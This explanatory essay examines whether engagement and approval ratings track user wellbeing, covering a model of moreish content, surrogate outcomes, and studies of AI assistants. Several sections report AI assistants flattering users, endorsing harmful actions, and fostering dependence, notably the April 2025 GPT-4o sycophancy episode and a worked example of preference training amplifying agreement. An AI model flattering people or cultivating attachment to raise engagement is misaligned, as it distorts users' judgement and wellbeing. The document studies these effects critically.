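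In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self can end the visit only when the impulsive self has lost interest. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's judgement as the user's welfare. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
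- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

The first part of a visit lasts until the reflective self has had enough. That takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The user then stays for as long as items keep hooking her impulsive self, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs her *W*. So

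average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. If nothing on the platform is moreish, the user views 10 items on average and gains 5 units of welfare. If the platform raises *p* to 0.8, she views 14 items but gains only 1 unit. When *p* is five sixths, she views 15 items and gains nothing. Above that, her reflective self would rather not open the app, so her average falls from 15 items to none. A platform that kept raising *p* would see engagement rise in each test until its keenest users deleted their accounts.

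The platform could also have reached 14 items by offering more content worth staying for. With *p* at zero and *q* at about 0.93, the user again views 14 items on average, but her welfare is 7 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of the two it has done.

The formulas also give the condition under which more engagement means less welfare. Suppose a change to the platform leaves *v* and *W* alone and adds *a* items that the reflective self wants and *b* items that it doesn't. The visit gets longer, but welfare falls if

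*W* × *b* > (*v* − *W*) × *a*

With the numbers above, an unwanted item does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, so the change does net harm unless it adds at least two wanted items for each unwanted one.

Making items more moreish can benefit users, because the things that hook people are often also the things they value. Suppose an item's value *v* rises with its moreishness *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, welfare rises from 5 to 6 and the average visit lengthens from 10 items to 11. But if the platform kept raising *p* until visits were as long as possible, at nearly 19 items, welfare would fall to zero.

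The model assumes that welfare is what the reflective self values, though a hedonist might object that an unplanned hour of funny videos was still fun. But it also favours platforms by assuming that users know what a visit will do to them and stay away if it isn't worth it. In the model, therefore, nobody can be worse off on average for having the app. Real people may misjudge the effects of a visit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.

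An assistant can lengthen conversations by helping with a harder part of the problem, which gives the user a reason to stay, or by ending each answer with a tempting offer to say more.

### Asking users instead of watching them

Platforms can ask people what they think of the posts they see. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had surveyed users on whether particular posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to predict their answers. When Facebook gave less prominence to posts it predicted users would call bad for the world, people saw less objectionable material but opened the app less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.

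The survey asked about the world, not the user's own life, so it did not measure wellbeing. But the episode shows what can happen to a survey measure inside a company that also counts visits. Facebook treated the drop in visits as a drawback, although it might have meant that people were wasting less time on the site rather than getting less from it.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

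Chat assistants give companies a more direct signal, because raters and users say which answers they like. Even a slight preference for agreement in these ratings can produce a sycophantic assistant. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time. The standard reward model would then give that answer a reward about 0.2 higher, which is ln(0.55/0.45).

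The developer then trains the assistant to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible assistant under this objective multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

e^(gap/β)

With a β of 0.1, the odds of agreeing go up by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that used to agree half the time agrees 88% of the time. If the developer halves the penalty, it agrees 98% of the time. Although the raters were nearly indifferent, the assistant learns to agree almost always because agreeing slightly raises its score in every conversation. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and other rewards, such as those for correct answers, can counteract the effect.

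Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute and the community had said yes. They endorsed 47% of a set of mostly harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

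These percentages leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, the general advice figure covers only 885 of 3,027 questions, so the share of all answers that openly endorsed the user must have been much lower. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced these models. The results are good evidence that the assistants of that period flattered people, but they can't show that ratings were the cause.

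### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of approval failing as an objective. The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

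OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a small preference for agreement has a large effect once little else opposes it. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the buttons.

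Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on the list of things they were checking and no automated test covered it. The company gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease, which it later described as the wrong call. It promised to let problems of behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to offer some users an early version to comment on.

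Later in 2025, OpenAI said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people did what they came for. A company may lose some approval by moving away from flattery. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared answers to people's online requests for advice and rated GPT-4o above its successor, GPT-5, on everything except sycophancy. The two models differ in many ways, so flattery may not explain the preference, but a company that relied on those ratings would have kept the older model.

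### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three randomised experiments, with 2,405 Americans in all, to find out what sycophantic answers do to the people who read them. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit's users had blamed the person asking, while GPT-4o had sided with them. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what "they" had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take one of the two positions. Afterwards everyone answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the critical one:

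| Answer, from 1 to 7 | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that chose between the two replies by rated quality or by intention to return would have picked the sycophantic one in all three experiments. That reply also made people less willing to apologise. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, which is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read praise.

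Changing the tone of the reply doesn't seem to solve the problem. Warm, chatty replies affected people's judgement about as much as neutral replies that took the same side. Participants trusted a reply more when they were told a person had written it, but its sycophancy influenced them no more than when they thought it came from an AI.

In the live chat, the researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and none of the experiments had a neutral reply. (Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.) Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and we can't tell from the experiments how much.

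Whether praise made participants' judgement worse also depends on who was right. In the imagined disputes, the crowd had blamed the person asking, which is some reason to think it did. The real conflicts were ambiguous, and nobody heard the other side. Some of those participants probably had nothing to apologise for, and the critical version made their judgement worse.

Participants gave all their answers right after a single conversation. The experiments show that sycophancy changes what people intend to do. That probably affects some friendships, but Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone made up with the other person. Likewise, the "dependence" in their title mostly means how likely participants said they were to use the AI again.

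### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, did follow up with people later. It recruited 2,302 British adults, who chose a topic from health, careers and relationships. Most then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem of their own, while a randomly chosen control group talked with it about their hobbies. Participants filled in wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% responded.

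Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Straight after the conversation, their wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's, by 0.09 on a combined score. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. They were no more likely than the control group to say that the advice had made them feel better.

The trial does not show that the advice was useless. Every group used a chatbot, and the control group got advice too, because GPT-4o tends to make suggestions whatever the topic. In that group, 59.5% reported following the advice. The trial therefore compared advice about a problem with a chat that included advice about a hobby. One conversation is also a small intervention, and someone who starts looking for a new job may take longer than three weeks to benefit.

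The result is more worrying as evidence of AI's influence on people. They followed advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. They were at little risk of harm because the researchers filtered out dangerous replies, which made up only 0.09% of the total. However, people seem to pay some attention to the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

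Those who followed the advice felt better afterwards than those who didn't. The control group showed the same pattern, if anything more strongly, so a company would be wrong to take the difference as proof that its advice works. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better three weeks later. Participants may also report both because they think the researchers hope to hear it.

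### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Approval can also change as people get used to a product. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an assistant that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

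To make these versions, Kirk and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found a direction in its internal activity associated with friendly, personal behaviour, such as joking or claiming to have feelings. Adding this direction while the model writes makes it more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes it cooler and more formal. The researchers could set the strength anywhere from −1 to +1. The table compares people who used the warmer versions with people who used the cooler ones. The first six rows are in points on a 0–100 scale.

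| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with cooler | Change in the difference over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the conversation was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Stable |
| Mood after talking | +2.5 | Shrank |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
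| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only before and after |

Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a day among people with a warm version of the AI and rose by 0.19 among those with a cool one. If both trends had continued, the two versions would have been rated equally engaging after about eleven more conversations. Preference-based training usually relies on ratings of single answers or short conversations, which measure the advantage of a warm manner when it is largest. A company that asked the same people a month later would be much less confident in choosing a warm version.

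Someone who likes an assistant less over time but becomes sadder at the end of each conversation seems to be starting to depend on it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cool one, one more develops it, an increase of about four percentage points. This evidence is fairly weak, because the extra growth in sadness among users of the warmer versions was only just significant. Most of the overall rise also came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the assistant, so it may partly reflect ordinary sadness at saying goodbye. The researchers' more persuasive point is that participants also came to feel less understood, whereas in a deepening friendship they would be expected to feel more understood.

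Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, and scores trended upwards over the period. This trend is consistent with developers following users' first impressions towards the peak, although they may have had other reasons.

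Talking daily to a warm version of an AI assistant for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with talking to a cool one. Plausible effects range from a loss of 0.05 standard deviations to a gain of the same size. On a life satisfaction question with a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.05 standard deviations is 0.1 points, twice what an excellent assistant might achieve. The trial therefore rules out large benefits and harms, but not smaller effects that would matter across 100 million users.

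Kirk and colleagues also randomised what people talked about. Those who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed British politics. The emotional group seemed no worse off than people in a separate study who had spoken to the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have done neither good nor harm. This last comparison is less reliable because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

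### Heavy use and loneliness

In another four-week randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), OpenAI and MIT compared text with a neutral and an engaging voice, and personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. Its best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and spent less time with others. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the format and topic of the conversations but let participants decide how long to talk.

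Heavy chatbot users can end up much lonelier than other people even when the chatbot has helped them. Suppose that lonely people start the month at 8 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, and talking to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day brings them down to 7. Everybody else starts at 4, talks for ten minutes a day and stays at 4. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would correct the comparison in this example, but not in every case. Someone whose partner leaves her in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if neither causes the other.

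The same caution applies to research on AI companions, chatbots with a persona that people treat as a friend or partner. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; final version published in Nature Human Behaviour as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, 2026) surveyed users about their wellbeing and whether they mainly wanted information, entertainment or a personal relationship from the chatbot. People with few friends who turned to a companion for emotional support reported lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as a possible effect of the companions. That may be true, but people also confide more when their lives are going badly, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

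A company can use this correlation to monitor its product even without knowing the cause. If heavy users tend to be lonely, time spent is a poor sign that the product is doing people good, and a sudden rise in someone's use may be a reason to check on them. To find out whether long conversations make people lonelier, the company would have to vary conversation length at random, for instance by having the assistant suggest a break to a randomly chosen half of users.

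### Chatbots built to treat people

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot designed as treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of it in 2025. They had trained it on conversations written by mental health experts, and staff monitored its exchanges with participants, who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, the symptoms of Therabot users had improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

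Therabot's users benefited and also rated their relationship with it highly, which suggests that people can be helped by a chatbot they like. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while those with the chatbot expect to improve and have someone checking on them. The trial doesn't show whether Therabot works better than an ordinary assistant would. Its participants were also unwell, so they had more room to improve than the general population in the British trials.

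Developers may be tempted to optimise for use even when an app is meant to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes Flourish, a wellbeing app for students whose AI coach encourages them to act on their problems and spend time with other people. The app also rewards each check-in with badges and streaks. These rewards may keep students using the app long enough to benefit, or may keep them checking in to protect a streak after the app has stopped helping. The number of check-ins doesn't show which is happening.

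### Which ratings agreed with later wellbeing

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated warm versions of the assistant as more engaging and likeable than cool ones, but the warm versions did not improve emotional health. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between warm and cool versions, and neither did the later health measures.

The comparison between topics shows the same pattern. People liked the assistant about 2 points out of 100 more when they talked about emotional matters than when they talked about politics. But they rated those conversations 4.3 points less helpful, and their emotional health ended up slightly worse. Choosing by helpfulness would therefore have picked the option with the better health outcome in both comparisons, while choosing by likeability would have picked it in neither. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two comparisons in one trial and both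 health differences were tiny, but companies can ask users about helpfulness as easily as they can ask about liking.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that users' reports agreed with their measured wellbeing. Participants whose version of GPT-4o had access to their questionnaire answers and personal details followed its advice slightly more often than people with the ordinary version, and their wellbeing was 0.05 higher two to three weeks later. Among people who had followed the advice, those with the personalised version were also slightly more likely to say that it had made them feel better. However, the personalised group did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the assistant was personalised by remembering earlier conversations, and this had no effect on health, so the benefit may depend on what the assistant knows.

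A rating of helpfulness is still only an opinion, and none of these trials optimised an assistant to raise it. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies higher, and quality is a measure close to helpfulness. Someone told that she did nothing wrong may sincerely feel helped. Users can probably judge helpfulness best when they can check the result themselves, such as whether a formula now works, and worst when the assistant is their only source of feedback on their behaviour.

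## Predicting long-term outcomes from early signals

Most of the trials that followed up with users of AI assistants lasted a month or less. The nurse won't know for about three years whether the café was a good investment, and a company can't wait that long to choose between versions A and B. It usually chooses within weeks, and training needs a score for each answer almost as soon as the assistant has written it. The company therefore has to predict later outcomes from early signals.

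Online platforms have worked on this problem for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts three days to three months. The participants agreed that platforms care most about business results over longer periods, which experiments this short can't measure.

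Even if a company could wait, it would still have to work out which answers had caused a result, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. By the time the café succeeds or fails, the nurse may have had 1,000 conversations with the assistant and taken advice from her bank, and a large office may have opened across the street. A randomised trial can show whether version B as a whole left people better off, but it can't easily show which of B's answers helped. Suppose a very good assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points over a year, and each of a user's 300 conversations contributes equally, adding less than 0.0002 points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting the effect of one conversation would take about 2.3 billion people in each arm.

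### Surrogates and a heart drug

A *surrogate* is an early outcome that researchers use to predict an action's effect on a later outcome. For example, cancer researchers may check whether surgery shrinks a tumour, because finding out how long patients live takes years.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. Once we know someone's surrogate outcome, also knowing whether she had the treatment must not improve our prediction of her later outcome. If tumour size is the proposed surrogate for survival, for example, two patients with tumours of the same size must have the same life expectancy even if only one had surgery. If the surgery also damages the heart, their life expectancies will differ, and tumour size fails the criterion even though patients with smaller tumours live longer.

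In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs improved a surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so the trial tested whether suppressing those beats would save lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to one of the drugs. According to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Most of the deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, so the drugs apparently suppressed the milder irregular beats while making fatal rhythms more likely.

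*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate tends to go with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A company would face the same paradox if users who return the next week tend to be doing well, and a new version of its assistant got more users to return but left people worse off.

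Blood pressure is a much better surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites a study of 123 trials of blood pressure drugs, with more than 600,000 participants. The more the drugs lowered systolic pressure, the more they reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between patients' blood pressure and their health, because it compares treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the outcome. To justify a surrogate for wellbeing in the same way, an AI company would need many trials of product changes that measured both the surrogate and wellbeing.

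### Combining several early outcomes

A single surrogate is unlikely to capture everything an action does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with an experiment that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the children will finish high school, but so far they have data only up to age ten. They proceed in three steps:

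1. They find a separate set of older records that include both the children's situation at ten and whether they later graduated. From these they estimate how well enrolment, test scores and height at ten predict graduation.
2. They use this model to predict each child's chance of graduating in the cash experiment. The prediction is the child's *surrogate index*.
3. They compare the average prediction for children whose parents got the cash with the average for the others. The difference is the forecast effect.

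Suppose that in the older records, each extra mark on the test goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and being enrolled at age ten goes with a chance that is 30 points higher. If the cash raises test scores by 5 marks and enrolment by 10 percentage points, the forecast rise in the graduation rate is 5 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 30 = 5 percentage points.

This forecast is right only under three assumptions:

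- *Unconfoundedness* means that the people who got the treatment are comparable with those who didn't, which random assignment ensures.
- *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early outcomes together.
- *Comparability* means that the early outcomes predict the later one in the same way in the older records as in the experiment.

Using several early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who has learned from informative adverts that people who click tend to buy. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a forecast based only on clicks is too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site should reduce the error, because most clickbait visitors will leave quickly.

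Early outcomes can still mislead if an unmeasured factor affects both them and the later outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use an app more both this week and next year. Past records therefore show a strong link between early and later use, but getting a busy person to open the app more this week won't give her more free time next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even when the early outcomes capture every route by which a product affects the later outcome, and develops a correction that uses past experiments. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another correction.

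*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that a forecast can also be too high because of what happened later to the people in the older records. If children with good test scores at ten went on to get scholarships, the model counts the benefits of those scholarships as effects of the test scores. The forecast will then be too high for children in a new programme if they don't get scholarships.

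### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. An experiment had assigned people at random, and other researchers had followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to forecast them using a model built on three other sites. In fact, the Riverside programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over the nine years. The table compares two ways of estimating that figure early:

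| Quarters of data available | Average effect so far | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then declined, so a forecast made after six quarters that assumed the effect would last would have been almost twice the true effect. The surrogate index gave a nearly correct estimate at that point, seven and a half years before the last results came in.

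Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters of data were enough only because they already knew the true long-term effect. A forecast from two quarters would have been about half the true effect, with a standard error of only 0.3 points. The standard error measures chance variation, not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

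Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside went on to work slightly less than people with the same early record at the other sites. The forecast may have stayed accurate despite this because an error equal for participants and non-participants cancels out when we compare them.

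Bernard and colleagues tried the method on nine other randomised trials with results 5 to 20 years later, including trials of cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. On average it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, whichever version they used. For life satisfaction, an error of that size would be twice the gain we could expect from an excellent assistant. They also found no evidence that the error was smaller when the early outcomes predicted the later one more accurately. A company therefore can't validate a surrogate index just by showing that it predicts which users will do well.

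Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be sensible for cash grants, whose unmeasured effects are probably mostly good, but it would be dangerous for a product that can cause harm that the early outcomes don't measure.

### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose that among past students, each extra point on practice exercises went with 0.5 more marks in the exam. A company builds a homework tool that raises practice scores by 10 points, so it forecasts a gain of 5 marks. But the tool also does some of the thinking for the students, and the thinking they no longer practise costs them 8 marks. The true effect is

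0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3

The forecast includes only the first part of this sum. The tool does harm whenever the second part exceeds 5 marks, even if practice scores predicted exam marks accurately before the tool existed. Records from a million more past students would make the estimate of the 0.5 more precise but would not help estimate the 8, because none of those students had the tool. Prentice's criterion fails because a student who scores 70 in practice with the tool can expect 8 marks fewer in the exam than one who scores 70 without it. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial also improved practice scores and worsened exam results.

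The company might have caught the problem with a short quiz that students take without the tool. Suppose that in the older records, each extra quiz mark predicts 0.8 more exam marks, and each extra practice point predicts only 0.1 more among students with the same quiz mark. If the tool raises practice scores by 10 points and lowers quiz scores by 5, the forecast change in exam marks is 1 − 4 = −3, which is correct. If the quiz detects only half of the harm and scores fall by 2.5, the forecast is 1 − 2 = −1. This understates the harm but is still enough to stop the company from releasing the tool.

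Using practice scores to choose among many tools would probably make the error larger, because tools that do more of the thinking produce higher scores. Participants in the platform workshop described a similar problem. A team might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

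### What platforms have learned

Most workshop participants thought effects rarely change sign between short and long experiments. They suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that looked for an experiment whose result was statistically significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none. They also report Google's finding that short-run effects usually go in the same direction as long-run effects.

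*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked how often early forecasts would have led Netflix to the right decision. The tests covered 1,098 variants of the algorithms that personalise what subscribers see. The researchers used only the first 14 days of data to forecast each variant's average effect over 63 days, then compared the forecast with the actual result.

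The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but always answering "no difference" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant difference. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the forecast, 79% were also significant improvements over the full 63 days. These made up 65% of all such improvements, and none of the variants selected for launch turned out to be significantly worse.

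Even if shorter tests miss a third of improvements, Netflix could find as many as before by running about 53% more tests, and cutting tests from nine weeks to two could allow up to four times as many. But its "long term" is only two months, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of the outcome is already known when the forecast is made. Netflix has since built a better proxy metric from several components. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the metric's developers compared ways of making launch decisions on 123 past tests. Netflix then adopted the metric and had used it in 257 tests by the time of the paper.

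The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. When Pinterest tested badges, the number of people using the site each day rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow. When the music service Pandora tested how many adverts to play, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Changes to the quality of content are among the main exceptions to the rule that effects keep their sign. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases:

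| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications | People spent less time on the site | After a year, they spent more |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks | After three months, it was higher than without the change |
| Facebook weakened its quality controls for a random group | Activity was higher after one month | After two years, it was lower |

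Users presumably need time to learn whether a service is worth their attention. When Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, they searched more to finish the same task, but gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Versions A and B of the assistant also differ mainly in quality. A user may need to get bad advice several times before she trusts version A less, so the general rarity of reversals is only weak evidence that one won't happen here.

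### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can use them to find out which early signals predict later effects. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that chance differences between groups can make early and late effects look closely related across experiments, even when there are no effects at all. Suppose the company repeatedly compares two groups of users who both have the same version of its product. By chance, one group will sometimes contain more enthusiastic users, who visit more both in the first week and six months later.

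One remedy is to split the users of each experiment at random into two halves, each with people on both versions, and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance variation that inflates the early effect in the first half then has no influence on the late effect in the second, so any remaining relationship between the two effects is more likely to be real.

A complicated index is often not worth building. The workshop's participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric the company wants to predict. They also preferred surrogates they could explain to decision-makers. For wellbeing, the simplest surrogate would be life satisfaction after a few weeks, but it would work badly for changes that people get used to, such as the end of a relationship.

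*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested ways of choosing which customers to target in order to raise revenue over 18 months, and found a clear advantage for the index over early revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison between the index and actual 18-month revenue had low statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

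Google's research on proxy metrics, which Sigerson and colleagues summarise, shows that the best surrogate depends on the size of the experiment. In a small experiment, a company may need a signal that responds strongly to product changes, even if it is only loosely related to the goal. In a larger one, it can use a noisier signal that is more closely related to the goal. The biggest AI companies can run larger experiments than a start-up, so they could rely more on delayed surveys and less on thumbs-up ratings.

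### Keeping some users on the old version

To check a surrogate, a company needs at least a few experiments that run long enough to measure the real outcome. It can create a *holdout group*, a random set of users who keep the old version for months or years after everyone else gets the new one. The table's comparison for Facebook's quality controls came from such a group, although that group had the worse version.

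Holdout groups require engineers to maintain an old version of the product, and they leave some users without improvements. The other users' version also keeps changing, so after a year the difference between the groups reflects dozens of changes rather than the one the company wanted to test.

Companies usually end an experiment early if the results look terrible, so they have little evidence on whether a bad early result predicts a bad later one. They are also most likely to keep a holdout group for their biggest changes, and a surrogate that works for those may not work for a minor change to an assistant's tone. Similarly, a surrogate that works for notifications may fail for rankings.

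Nearly all of this evidence concerns retention, engagement or revenue. It shows that platforms can often predict whether people will keep using a product, but it doesn't show that they can predict whether those people will be better off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, usage and wellbeing could both be predictable and still move in opposite directions. To test surrogates for wellbeing, a company would have to survey people in its holdout group about their lives, or get their permission to look at their exam results and bank balances.

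Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests a goal between retention and welfare: recommender systems should serve the preferences people have when they think carefully about their future. It recommends outside surveys of whether users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control. Survey answers would be available much sooner than data on someone's finances in three years, and a platform would be less likely to mistake them for engagement.

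### School effects that fade and return

Surrogates can also make an action look worse than it is. Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, assigned young children to classes at random. *How does your kindergarten classroom affect your earnings?* (2011), by the economist Raj Chetty and his co-authors, linked the pupils to tax records. Children from better classes had higher test scores at the end of the year. Their test-score advantage faded in later grades, but they earned more as young adults.

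A good class may have taught children habits such as making an effort and getting on with others, which standardised tests don't measure well. Athey and colleagues cite this research as a reason to doubt that test scores satisfy Prentice's criterion. A forecast based on scores several years after kindergarten would have missed most of the benefit and been less accurate than one based on scores at the end of the first year, so a later measurement isn't always a better guide to the final outcome.

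A school wouldn't know what to copy from this finding, because Chetty and his co-authors judged the quality of a child's class by how well the other children in it did on end-of-year tests. A good class could therefore mean a good teacher, helpful classmates or something else. The experiment was designed to test smaller classes, which had no clear effect on adult earnings, though the estimate was imprecise.

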